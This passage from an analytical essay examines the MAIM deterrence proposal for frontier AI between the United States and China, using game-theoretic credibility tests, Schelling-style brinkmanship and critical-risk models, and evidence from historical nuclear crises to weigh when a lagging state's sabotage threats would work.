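Rehman and colleagues, RAND researchers whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that halting would leave the leader about as badly off as being attacked, since it loses the program either way, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a leader determined to race. If the laggard directs its worst threats at the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the leader has a reason to choose safer ones. The leader would also have to spend money on defenses instead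 of research. This reply is fair, but it defends a more modest goal than stopping the project.

The laggard could make it easier for the leader to give in by also accepting limits on its own AI development. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own development in exchange for an American slowdown. American leaders could then present the result as a mutual agreement.

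### The missing red line

A nuclear launch is an unmistakable event, but Wildeford and Delaney see nothing like it in a steady run of small AI upgrades.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole institute. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, the first three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to detect a crossing and explain the line clearly. The other four conditions are that the state has the means to act, that it has the will to act, that the threatened harm outweighs the rival's gain, and that the rival responds to harms and gains at all.

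According to the essay, MAIM has trouble with each of the three conditions about the line. Developers improve many abilities at once, so training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Its abilities can also grow considerably after training, as people find better ways to use it. If developers cannot predict how capable a model will become, a foreign government has little chance of doing so.

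Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not specified how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Governments can clarify a vague line through talks. If talks fail, a rival can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the leader has gone too far.

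The power grid is an imperfect comparison, because a state that attacked it would know it was doing something new. An AI company can move from assisted to autonomous research by handing its models a little more of the work each month. The MIRI essay predicts that the help models give researchers will increase smoothly.

The essay describes the deployment of systems capable of recursion as the last point at which a rival could react. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections allow months or years, and that if recursion turned out to be faster, states could use inspections to enforce earlier lines with wider margins.

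The essay favors much earlier lines, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Those lines would be clearer and easier to monitor, but the United States crossed them long ago. China could enforce one only by demanding that the United States dismantle what it has already built, which would turn a deterrent threat into a very ambitious compellent one.

### What the laggard can see

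A laggard with poor information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of each mistake, with China rather than the United States as the target of sabotage. In the first, American officials see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and activate plans for sabotage, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In the second, American spies fail to notice a powerful new kind of model, and China reaches superintelligence before the United States responds.

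The essay gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. First, better algorithms are harder to track than chips and data centers, which are fairly easy to count. The strength of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 surprised senior American officials even though they were watching China closely. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Third, the work takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites. Fourth, a state that catches foreign spies in one of its laboratories cannot easily tell whether they came to monitor the work or steal it.

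Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they consider this a problem with any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections, which a state could demand under threat of sabotage. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because the state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and needs a working threat to obtain inspections. The state might instead have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which would be unprecedented, according to the essay, and which the other side would have good reason to resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin with what each state can learn and do by itself, with international verification added later.

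That first stage is easier for China than for the United States. AI Frontiers calls security at American and allied laboratories "shockingly lax", while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that can watch its own people with few restrictions. The observability problem is probably least severe when China is watching. It would get worse if American companies improved their security or moved their research into smaller, scattered sites. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high as long as frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

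### How much time sabotage would buy

Even a successful attack might not delay the leader for long. The MIRI essay notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In simulations of an AI race between the United States and China, the two countries commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Mazarr argues that neither country could physically strike hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

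Sabotage that only delays a project may be a weak deterrent against a state that expects the project to bring it lasting dominance. The essay distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens some other harm. It argues that a laggard probably cannot threaten enough denial to deter the leader. The laggard would then have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and punishment carries a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

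Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident about denial. They describe frontier data centers as too large and hot to bury easily, and they think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. They hope MAIM will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can build a more verifiable arrangement, so it would not have to prevent superintelligence forever.

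A delay helps the laggard more when the gap is small. A six-month American delay would nearly close China's seven-month gap if Chinese companies kept up their pace, but it would make little difference if China were three years behind. However, a laggard that is only seven months behind also has less to fear from the leader. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination if no country ever gets far ahead. They wrote when China was about six months behind, and thought that AI capabilities were advancing at a manageable pace.

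An intelligence recursion could make even a short delay very valuable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it might let the leader expand its research so quickly that a few months' head start became an overwhelming advantage. China would then have much to fear and a chance to catch up, so *B* would be large. The case for a credible threat therefore depends heavily on both governments expecting such a recursion. If they expect gradual progress, a delay of a few months is worth much less.

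### How the leader can weaken the threat

The leader can make sabotage less attractive in three ways, which Mueller calls "protect and preempt," "threaten and respond," and "reassure and reward." Each mainly affects a different term in the credibility test.

| What the leader does | What changes | *s* × *B* | *e* × *C* | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10 | 9 | Yes |
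| Protects its projects | *s* falls from 50% to 40% | 8 | 9 | No |
| Threatens heavier retaliation | *C* rises from 90 to 120 | 10 | 12 | No |
| Reassures the laggard | *B* falls from 20 to 16 | 8 | 9 | No |

Small changes are enough in this example only because the left-hand and right-hand sides start out nearly equal. If a desperate laggard valued the delay at 60, the left-hand side would start at 30, and none of these measures would be enough by itself.

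Protection includes active defenses, concealment, hardened sites and spare capacity. Like a fait accompli, it takes effect whatever the laggard believes about the leader's future choices. But the leader has to spend money and slow its work in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's means of sabotage as protection, but such attacks could themselves start a major war.

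Retaliation can be cheaper, since the United States already has powerful armed forces. But threatening the obvious response, an attack on China's own AI projects, might not deter China. Mueller compares the laggard to a chess player who is happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen, because the leader has more to lose from the exchange. The United States would have to threaten something worse, and China might then doubt that the United States would carry out the threat in response to a limited attack. Announcing exactly what would trigger retaliation makes the threat more believable, but it also shows China how far it can safely go. The threat of retaliation is least effective against covert sabotage, because the attacker may expect to escape blame.

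Reassurance makes the laggard less afraid of what the leader will do with its advantage, so the laggard would gain less from delaying the leader's projects. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider preventive war especially plausible when a state will not or cannot credibly commit to not dominating its rivals. The United States could try to make such a commitment by deliberately leaving its AI projects open to attack, so that China could punish it for abusing its lead. Mueller thinks this would be difficult because the American industry is very large, has many redundant parts and belongs mostly to private firms.

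It would also conflict with protection, since a project cannot be both well defended and easy to attack. Resilience is easier to combine with the other strategies. Spare capacity helps the leader recover from an attack but gives it no new weapon, so the laggard has little reason to feel threatened.

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put resilience at the center of *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' military uses of AI. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI whatever course the race takes, not to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr also centers his alternative to MAIM on resilience, and adds formal commitments by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress.

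Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque and heavily hardened race would invite panic, and that defending against every current weakness would take a lot of time and effort. This is a serious problem for the leader, because a laggard that sees the defenses being built may decide that it has to act before they are ready. But this does not show that the leader would do better to stay vulnerable. Under the MAIM proposal, the leader would accept a permanent risk of sabotage in exchange for a more orderly rivalry, and a leader that can become resilient quietly and gradually has little reason to agree.

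### Why a follower may not want to threaten

Under the test so far, a delay to the United States counts as a gain for China. Mueller suggests that China might instead be a "fast follower", content to let Americans reach artificial general intelligence first because it expects to be better at using the technology. Attacking American projects would then be counterproductive, and spying on them would be the priority. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use a system that a private laboratory had built.

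If Chinese companies copy part of what American companies discover, an American delay costs them something too. Call this loss *F*. China would then carry out its threat only if

*s* × (*B* − *F*) > *e* × *C*.

With *s* at 50% and the other numbers unchanged, the threat stops being credible once *F* reaches 2. A follower that would lose even a tenth of the delay's value has no reason to attack.

A follower can gain from the leader's progress through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Chinese company that distills American models needs Americans to keep building stronger ones. In 2026, The Business Times reported that an American crackdown on distillation, along with chip restrictions, threatened the development of Chinese models. If losing access to American outputs would hurt Chinese companies, a halt in American progress would probably hurt them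 too. The size of the loss depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown.

The crackdown could therefore make China's threat of sabotage credible. Suppose distillation and other borrowing make *F* equal to 4. The left-hand side is then 8, and China leaves the American projects alone. If the crackdown cuts *F* to 1, the left-hand side rises to 9.5 and the threat becomes credible. Better security at the laboratories might offset this because it makes both theft and sabotage harder, but a ban on distillation would not, because it doesn't protect data centers.

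China may also find at some point that following no longer works. Delaney points out that its shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. This shortage would matter most during a recursion, when the leader could run far more automated researchers. China might then want to slow the leader down, but it would not have made the earlier threats that could have prepared the leader to take it seriously.

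Delaney guesses that there is a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these guesses gives a chance of about 25% that the dynamics of MAIM will slow AI in this way. The 70% may be too high because, according to Mazarr, the Chinese government does not yet see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Mazarr bases this on reports that Chinese experts mostly view the competition as gradual and consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as the strength of the best models.

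It is unclear whether any Chinese official has threatened to sabotage American AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney, Mazarr, and Hendrycks and Khoja all discuss such threats hypothetically, and none quotes a Chinese official making one. This is only weak evidence that Beijing has made no threat, since none of them surveys Chinese official statements and a government could make a threat privately. If American officials have received no threat, they have to infer China's intentions from its capabilities. This is difficult because hackers who can get into a laboratory to sabotage a model can also copy it.

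## How a laggard can show that it would risk escalation

China could take steps that make a major war more likely, and keep them up until the United States gives way, even if it would never choose such a war over an AI project and American officials know this. This pressure works even if sabotage would fail, because it targets American leaders, not their data centers.

### Threatening a risk instead of a war

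Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and illustrated it with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat may tip over even if neither of them wants it to. He has to create real danger, not just talk about it. Schelling observed that a government likewise can't simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

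Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of war that neither government fully controls. War could start from a false alarm, for example, or because a commander misreads the other side's maneuver. Schelling compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper on the way down, where a person may slip despite trying not to and drag along whoever is roped to him. China could raise the risk by putting its missile forces on alert or by sending warships close to American ones near Taiwan. Neither step is a decision to go to war, so the United States can't dismiss the danger just because it doubts that China would choose war.

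A threat that carries a moderate risk of war also leaves room for mistakes, unlike a threat of certain war. If a country threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war and its rival refuses to comply, there is still a 95% chance that both will avoid war. Leaders may take a peaceful outcome as proof that the threat was empty, even though a real one-in-twenty risk would usually end peacefully too.

All this assumes that a war can start without anyone deciding to start it. A roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for security scholars, identifies this assumption as the basis of Schelling's strategy, and many important conclusions about nuclear weapons rest on it. Schelling defended it by pointing out that several people share in a government's decision, that they disagree about what the enemy intends, and that the result may depend on who happens to be in the room. But if American leaders believe they can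 control events, China has to take more dangerous steps to frighten them.

### Critical risk

How much risk a side will bear depends on how it values winning, conceding and disaster. Suppose it holds out, and disaster follows with probability *r*. Otherwise it wins. It can then expect (1 − *r*) × win + *r* × disaster, and it does better to hold out as long as this is more than the value of conceding. The highest *r* it would accept is therefore

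critical risk = (win − concede) / (win − disaster).

In a dispute over an American AI project, the United States wins if the project continues and concedes by pausing it. China wins if the project pauses and concedes by accepting it. The payoffs below are invented.

| | Win | Concede | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that would still be ahead after a pause | 10 | 6 | −90 | 4% |
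| Laggard that fears the project | 10 | −20 | −90 | 30% |
| Leader that thinks a pause would forfeit everything | 10 | −40 | −90 | 50% |

With the values in the first two rows, China can win by creating a 5% risk of disaster. The United States would rather pause than accept that risk, which is still far below China's own limit. Schelling arrived at the same ratio when he asked how small a chance of carrying out a threat would still make a rival comply. He set winning at 1, conceding at 0 and disaster at −*X*, which gives a minimum chance of 1/(1 + *X*).

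The two sides in those rows differ only in how bad conceding would be for them, so being behind helps China only if it makes conceding worse for China. The result reverses in the third row, where American leaders believe that China would use a pause to overtake them for good. China would then have to go beyond its own limit to make them concede.

Researchers disagree about how much a laggard would lose by conceding. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the power that comes second in the race to AGI gets almost nothing and effectively loses its sovereignty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination. They point out that losing is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate completely, because other countries could resist it together and might catch up in time. If conceding is worth 5 to China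 instead of −20, China's critical risk is only 5%, slightly above the American 4%.

According to *Coercion, Survival, and War*, Saddam Hussein chose to face a ground war in 1991 that Iraq had only a slim chance of winning because giving in would have threatened his regime's survival. A Chinese government that saw yielding to an American AI project as a similar threat would be hard to intimidate, but very few people outside Beijing could know that it saw things this way.

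A laggard may want to threaten even when it expects to fail. Suppose China believes there is a 75% chance that the United States will refuse no matter what. If China says nothing, it gets −20. If it threatens to run a risk *r* of war if the United States refuses, it can expect 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−20 − 70*r*), which is better than −20 as long as *r* is below about 14%. Threatening certain war would give it −65 on average. So a desperate laggard has good reason to threaten moderate risks, and its threat doesn't show that it expects to get its way.

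### When neither side knows the other's limit

If both governments knew all these numbers, the side with the lower limit would give in at the start, and nobody would have to run any risk. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) and later work, the political scientist Robert Powell studied what happens when they don't. In his models, each state knows its own resolve and can only guess at the other's. A state can give up, or accept a further risk of disaster to stay in the contest. Staying in gives its rival some evidence that it is resolute.

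A simpler example, with uncertainty on only one side, shows where the danger comes from. China is either desperate or bluffing. If it is desperate, its limit is 30%. If it is bluffing, it values conceding at 8, so its limit is 2%. The United States thinks there is a 40% chance that China is desperate. China announces that unless the United States pauses, it will take a step that carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the step persuades the United States to pause, it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 to China. A desperate China would take the step, since conceding is worth −20 to it. A bluffing China would not, since conceding is worth 8.

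The United States gets 6 if it pauses at once. If it refuses, China backs down with a probability of 60%, and the United States gets 10. Otherwise China goes ahead, which carries a 5% chance of a disaster worth −90 to the United States. If no disaster happens, the United States now knows that China is desperate, so it pauses and gets 6. The average payoff when China goes ahead is therefore 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 90 = 1.2. Refusing brings 6.48 on average, so the United States refuses, and the two countries run a 2% risk of disaster. American leaders would have paused if they had known that China was desperate, but refusing was reasonable given what they knew.

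To prove its desperation, a laggard must also take a step riskier than a bluffer would accept. If the step carried a risk of only 1%, a bluffing China would take it in the hope of an American pause, so the United States would learn nothing from seeing it.

When China is also unsure about the United States, the more resolute side can lose. Suppose the American limit is really 4%, but Chinese leaders believe it is 50%. They may then give in at once, even though they would have accepted 30%. The same can happen in Powell's models, because a state acts on its beliefs about its rival as well as on its own resolve. The United States can therefore gain by convincing China that American leaders dread a pause, whether or not they do.

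Powell later added military strength in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), where a state chooses how much force to bring to bear. More force improves its chance of winning the fight but also creates more potential for nuclear escalation. A China that wanted to frighten the United States would have to find military moves that produced the intended level of danger, because it could not set that level directly. Some of those moves might also be useful in a war, which would make them more alarming than China meant them to be.

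### Signals and what they cost

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished signals that impose a loss on the sender whether or not it later backs down, which he called sinking costs, from signals that impose a loss only if it backs down, which he called tying hands. The signals open to China mix the two.

| Signal | What China could do | What it would cost China |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Disperse missiles or send ships to sea | Money, and a risk of accidents that begins at once |
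| Public red line | Name a kind of AI development it will not tolerate | Credibility, if the United States crosses the line and nothing happens |
| Delegated authority | Let local commanders respond without asking Beijing | Control over when the fighting starts and stops |
| Audience costs | Make a vow before the party or the public | Standing at home if it retreats, and room to compromise |

Putting forces on alert is hard to dismiss as talk. Slantchev's *Military Threats* treats military moves as costly acts that also change the distribution of power. If China disperses its missiles, for example, an American first strike would destroy fewer of them, so China would be better placed in a war. But the United States may see the dispersal as preparation for an attack.

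An alert also puts both sides at risk before the rival has had time to comply. In Schelling's example, a driver speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window, but may crash before the hitchhiker understands the demand. Suppose a Chinese alert adds a 1% chance of disaster each week. In return for certain victory, a leader that would accept at most a 4% risk of disaster would agree at the outset to about four weeks of alert, and a laggard that would accept 30% would agree to about 35 weeks. China should therefore demand something that the United States can do quickly. American companies could pause a training run within days. If China instead demanded that they dismantle their data centers, and this took six months, the alert would carry a 23% risk of disaster even if they cooperated fully.

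A public red line is easy to announce, but it becomes more convincing if Chinese leaders would suffer at home for failing to enforce it. Political scientists call this domestic penalty an audience cost. In the earlier example of two possible Chinas, if a public vow makes retreat worse by 10, the desperate government's limit rises from 30% to 40% and the bluffing government's limit rises from 2% to 12%. The bluffing government would now also take the step that carries a 5% risk, so the United States no longer needs to work out which government it is facing.

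Researchers have studied audience costs in autocracies as well as democracies, but American officials might doubt that Beijing, with so much control over the press, would suffer much for backing down. That same control could make Beijing's choice not to restrain the press informative. If it let state media build up public anger about an American project, it would make a later retreat harder for itself, which is why the signal might work.

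A government that can point to an existing danger has less need to make a public threat. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Attorney General Robert Kennedy delivered the most explicit American threat to the Soviet ambassador in private, so it created few audience costs. Sechser (2011) notes in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* that Moscow believed he spoke for the president. By then, both sides were also running a risk. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) fitted a model of brinkmanship to the crisis, and their results suggest that the outcome came very close to the brink.

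Delegating authority to local commanders comes closest to Schelling's ideal, a sealed box with a roulette wheel inside that starts a war if the wrong number comes up. Nobody can stop the wheel until the rival complies. If a commander can act alone, the threat's credibility depends less on whether leaders in Beijing would choose to fight. But the commander may act when they don't want him to, or continue after the United States has given in. Delegation would also be hard to prove, because the Chinese Communist Party keeps close control over the armed forces and American officials would probably assume that it had kept the final decision.

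### Looking reckless on purpose

Strategists use the phrase "rationality of irrationality" for the idea that a national leader can gain by seeming not to care about disaster. The rival then believes that disaster would hurt that leader less. If the United States thought that a bluffing China valued disaster at −20 instead of −90, it would estimate China's critical risk at nearly 7% instead of 2%.

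The evidence for this tactic is poor. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), the political scientist Roseanne McManus compared leaders' reputations for madness with their success at coercion. She found that such a reputation makes it harder for a leader to deter challenges in general. In a crisis, it is sometimes harmful too, though it may help under certain conditions. Her earlier paper, *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), argued that being seen as having extreme preferences about one issue is more useful than being seen as generally unstable. A rival can satisfy a leader who is fanatical about one issue. Coercion also requires believable assurances, as Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro stress in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), and a generally unstable leader would struggle to give them.

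By this reasoning, if China wanted to seem extreme, it would do better to be extreme about one issue, such as AI systems that carry out AI research with little human help, and calm about the rest.

*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* argues, against Schelling, that real human emotions bring chance into a crisis in ways that rational models do not predict. Leaders differ in how much risk they can bear and how well they control themselves. A step that China meant to frighten an American president might anger him instead, and Beijing could not have foreseen this by calculating critical risk.

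### What past crises show

Scholars have tested whether military superiority helps states in crises, mostly with data on nuclear weapons. These studies are relevant because a leader that could win through strength alone would have little to fear from a laggard's resolve.

The strongest evidence that nuclear superiority helps a state in a crisis comes from Kroenig (2013), *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He compared 52 cases from crises between nuclear-armed states, counting each state facing one opponent as a case. States with the larger nuclear arsenal achieved their goals 54% of the time, compared with 15% for those with the smaller one, and the relationship held after controlling for conventional strength and other factors. Scholars had long disputed whether superiority or resolve decides nuclear crises. Kroenig argued that superiority creates resolve, because the state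 with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one.

The critical risk formula suggests this effect may be modest. If superiority cut the American loss in a war from −90 to −40, the American limit would rise from 4% to 8%, still far below 30%. A state that loses little by conceding has little reason to risk war, even if the war would do it less damage.

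Kroenig's sample is also small. Its 52 cases come from only 26 pairings, each counted once from each side, and some of the pairings belong to the same crisis. Coding a few cases differently could change the result considerably. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a direct reply to Kroenig by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, argues that what matters is whether a state's arsenal would survive an attack.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied a different set of cases, and their results point the other way. They used a dataset of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, by states with and without nuclear weapons. They argued that such a threat works best when the challenger could seize what it is demanding, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. In their statistical tests, nuclear states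 were no more likely than other states to get their way. Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their later book, gives raw success rates of 20% (10 threats) for nuclear states and 32% for states without nuclear weapons. The rate was 16% for nuclear states whose target had no nuclear weapons.

These figures make it hard to believe that an overwhelming advantage in destructive power usually wins concessions. They don't show that nuclear weapons weaken a state's threats, because ten successes at a rate of 20% imply only about 50 threats, and six more successes would have closed the gap.

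The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig asked which of two nuclear states came out ahead in a crisis, which could be the one defending the status quo. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether demands for change succeeded. As Sechser explains, the dataset includes only explicit demands for a material change, backed by a threat of force. It leaves out Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed the border, but a Chinese demand to shut down a running AI project would count. The dataset also excludes threats without a clear demand, so it misses some of the vaguer behavior that brinkmanship depends on.

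Success rates are also misleading because states choose what to demand and when. Suppose a strong state demands 80% of a disputed territory, a weak state demands 20%, and each succeeds half the time. The strong state gains four times as much on average despite having the same success rate. A state that expects to lose may also avoid the crisis and never appear in the data.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser) argues that when states can see a crisis coming and stay out of it, those that enter tend to be well matched in capability and commitment. Nobody can then predict the winner, and what the two sides signal during the crisis decides the outcome. A large nuclear advantage should help when a threat takes the target by surprise, because the target had no chance to avoid the confrontation. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and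 Glaser, 2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, close to the 35% that *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) gives for compellence in general.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues more broadly that the results conflict because nuclear crises do not all work in the same way. Findings therefore depend on the researcher's choice of cases, methods and coding, and an average over many crises is a weak guide to any particular one, including one over AI.

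### Why strong states' demands fail

Strong states often fail to coerce even very weak ones. *Coercion, Survival, and War* finds that weaker states resisted American coercion in half the cases since the Second World War, and that half of those failures ended in war.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) offers an explanation based on reputation, in which the target fears that giving in once will lead to more demands. Suppose living with one American demand would be worth −5 to China, which gives China a critical risk of 15%. If Chinese leaders expect three more demands of the same size, the total is −20 and China's critical risk rises to 30%. The United States may see only the first demand and not understand why China resists so strongly.

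In Sechser's formal model, a challenger that understood how much the target cares about its reputation could demand less or offer something in return. But militarily strong challengers are more likely to underestimate this concern and offer too little compensation. Sechser illustrates this with a single case, the Soviet Union's territorial demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin believed he could easily win a war but preferred to avoid one, so he moderated his demands during the talks. The Finns still refused, and he attacked. The model explains how such a failure can happen, but one case can't show how often reputation is the cause.

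This applies most directly to American demands, such as a demand that China open its AI laboratories to inspectors. If China makes the demand, the target is the stronger state, which would normally have less to fear from giving in once. AI may be an exception, because if a pause let China catch up, China would be more powerful when it made its next demand. The United States would therefore also have a reason to refuse the first one.

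### What carries over to AI

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the worst outcome of a crisis over AI could be the same as in the crises that Kroenig studied. The central lesson about what a country loses by conceding also applies. His argument about superiority is harder to apply, because in his theory the larger arsenal helps by reducing the damage its owner expects to suffer, and a better language model does not protect an American city from a missile. AI would give American leaders this kind of resolve only if it gave them much better defenses or a way to destroy Chinese weapons first.

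Delay also has a different effect here, because the leader can keep training during a crisis. Suppose a Chinese alert again adds a 1% risk each week, and China will give up once the American project is finished. If the project needs three more weeks, the United States can hold out at a total risk of about 3%, which is below its 4% limit. If it needs ten more weeks, the total risk is almost 10%, so the United States does better to pause. China would therefore have to act early, before it could be certain that the project was dangerous. If a breakthrough came suddenly, the crisis would look more like the surprise cases of Downes and Glaser, where capabilities matter more.

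A laggard that creates a danger also has to know when to end it. The United States could see Soviet missiles leave Cuba in 1962, but if China can't tell whether an American laboratory has stopped training, it won't know when to call off its alert. American leaders who foresee this have less reason to comply, because the alert might continue even if they did.

An AI project can also cause a disaster without any war. Tan finds that the risk of a catastrophe shared by everyone does not restrain a race already under way, since a country that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. The critical risk formula gives a similar result. Suppose the American project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −90, and China would run the same risk if the United States paused. Winning is now worth 0 to the United States and conceding is worth −3.6, so the American critical risk is 3.6/90, or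 4%, the same as before. If China also paused and the danger disappeared, conceding would be worth 6 and winning 0, and the United States would want to stop even without a threat.

What a laggard demands may matter more than how it signals that it would risk escalation. Nobody would believe that China would risk nuclear war over a two-week halt, but if China demanded that the United States give up its lead, the United States would become as desperate as China. A limit on self-improving AI that both countries accepted might avoid both problems.

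## Which commitment comes first, and when a threat turns into an attack

A threat of sabotage helps the laggard only while an attack could still set the leader back, and the leader's progress eventually makes that impossible. Before then, the laggard has to make a deal, attack, or accept whatever the leader does next. It may attack even if both sides would prefer a deal, because the leader cannot easily make a credible promise to keep the deal after the danger has passed.

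### A threat that expires

Suppose an American project starts in January with one model at one site. As in the earlier sabotage example, a successful attack would be worth 20 to China, and the risk of war would lower its payoff by 9 on average. During the year, the Americans store copies of the model, spread their chips across more sites and get better at recovering from attacks, so the chance that sabotage would work falls from 80% to 50% and then to 20%.

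| | Chance that sabotage works | Expected value of sabotage | Expected cost of war | Net gain to China from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| June | 50% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| December | 20% | 4 | 9 | −5 |

China's threat is credible in January and June but not in December, even though China is no weaker by then and dislikes the project just as much.

The last column also shows the concession China would need in return for leaving the project alone: 7 in January, 1 in June and nothing in December. American negotiators therefore gain by stalling, and American engineers help them by working faster, since a shorter schedule leaves China less time to attack or bargain. Because China can foresee this, it has good reason to demand a settlement in January and to attack if it doesn't get one. Waiting until June would leave it 6 worse off.

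Haste is dangerous for the leader if the laggard notices it. Chinese officials who expect the project to stay vulnerable for another year have time to negotiate. If they learn that it will be invulnerable by next week, they have to decide at once whether to attack, perhaps with poor intelligence.

The timing of a concession matters as well as its size. Suppose that in January the United States offers China something worth 3 immediately and something worth 5 in December. The total is 8, which is more than China could gain by attacking. But by December China will no longer have a credible threat, so the United States could withhold the second concession. If China expects this, it values the offer at little more than 3 and attacks.

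The table favors China by assuming that Chinese officials know from the start that the project is dangerous. Suppose instead that they think the chance it is dangerous is 30% in January and 60% in June, and are certain only in December. Sabotage is then worth 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 in January, 0.6 × 10 = 6 in June and 4 in December. These values are all below 9, so China never has a credible threat, though it would have had one in January if its officials had already been certain of the danger.

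The laggard would therefore do best to commit early, when it has the least evidence that it needs to. An early threat is also more likely to work, because a leader that has not yet paid for a project is more willing to drop it. The leader does best to reveal a project late, when the laggard can do little about it. This timing favors the leader unless something frightens the laggard well in advance.

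### When both powers commit

In the game of chicken, either side can win by committing first, so both have a reason to rush. Suppose each government plans to bind itself on a random day in the next 100 days, unless it first hears that the other has done so, and the news takes ten days to arrive. The chance that both commit before either hears about the other is then 19%. Each loses 10 if that happens. Otherwise each is as likely to win 1 as to lose 1, so each can expect −1.9 on average. If neither had any way to commit, each could expect −0.1. Even if the news took only one day, each could expect about −0.2, which is still worse than if neither could commit.

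In AI, the news could take much longer than ten days to arrive, because Chinese officials may not recognize an American data center as a commitment. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September could shorten the delay, but only if they also used it to announce their intentions.

Most commitments penalize retreat but don't rule it out, so two committed powers can still back down, though they are less likely to. Suppose each government has made a public vow, and breaking it would lower that government's payoff by 3. Such a vow would help either government if it were the only one to make it, but puts both in more danger when both do. With the payoffs used earlier, each now does better by going on as long as the chance that its rival will go on is below 40%, instead of 10%. In the equilibrium where both act at random, each goes on 40% of the time, and they collide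 16% of the time instead of 1%.

### When the two sides misread each other

The United States and China may disagree about how far the chance of successful sabotage has fallen. If American officials put it at only 20%, they will offer China nothing, and Chinese officials who still put it at 50% will attack. It is safer for China to underestimate its chances, because it then gives up a threat it could have carried out, and the project continues in peace.

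The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 began with a misjudgment of this kind, according to James Fearon in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. They refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they believed Japan, as the weaker power, would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japanese ones, but could not use it to win concessions. Russia would not have believed an unsupported claim that Japan could win, and a detailed explanation of Japan's plan would have helped Russia prepare.

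China could be in a similar position. It may know more about weaknesses in American laboratories than American officials realize, and it would lose that advantage by describing them. The United States might then, like Russia, dismiss a Chinese threat because it comes from the weaker side.

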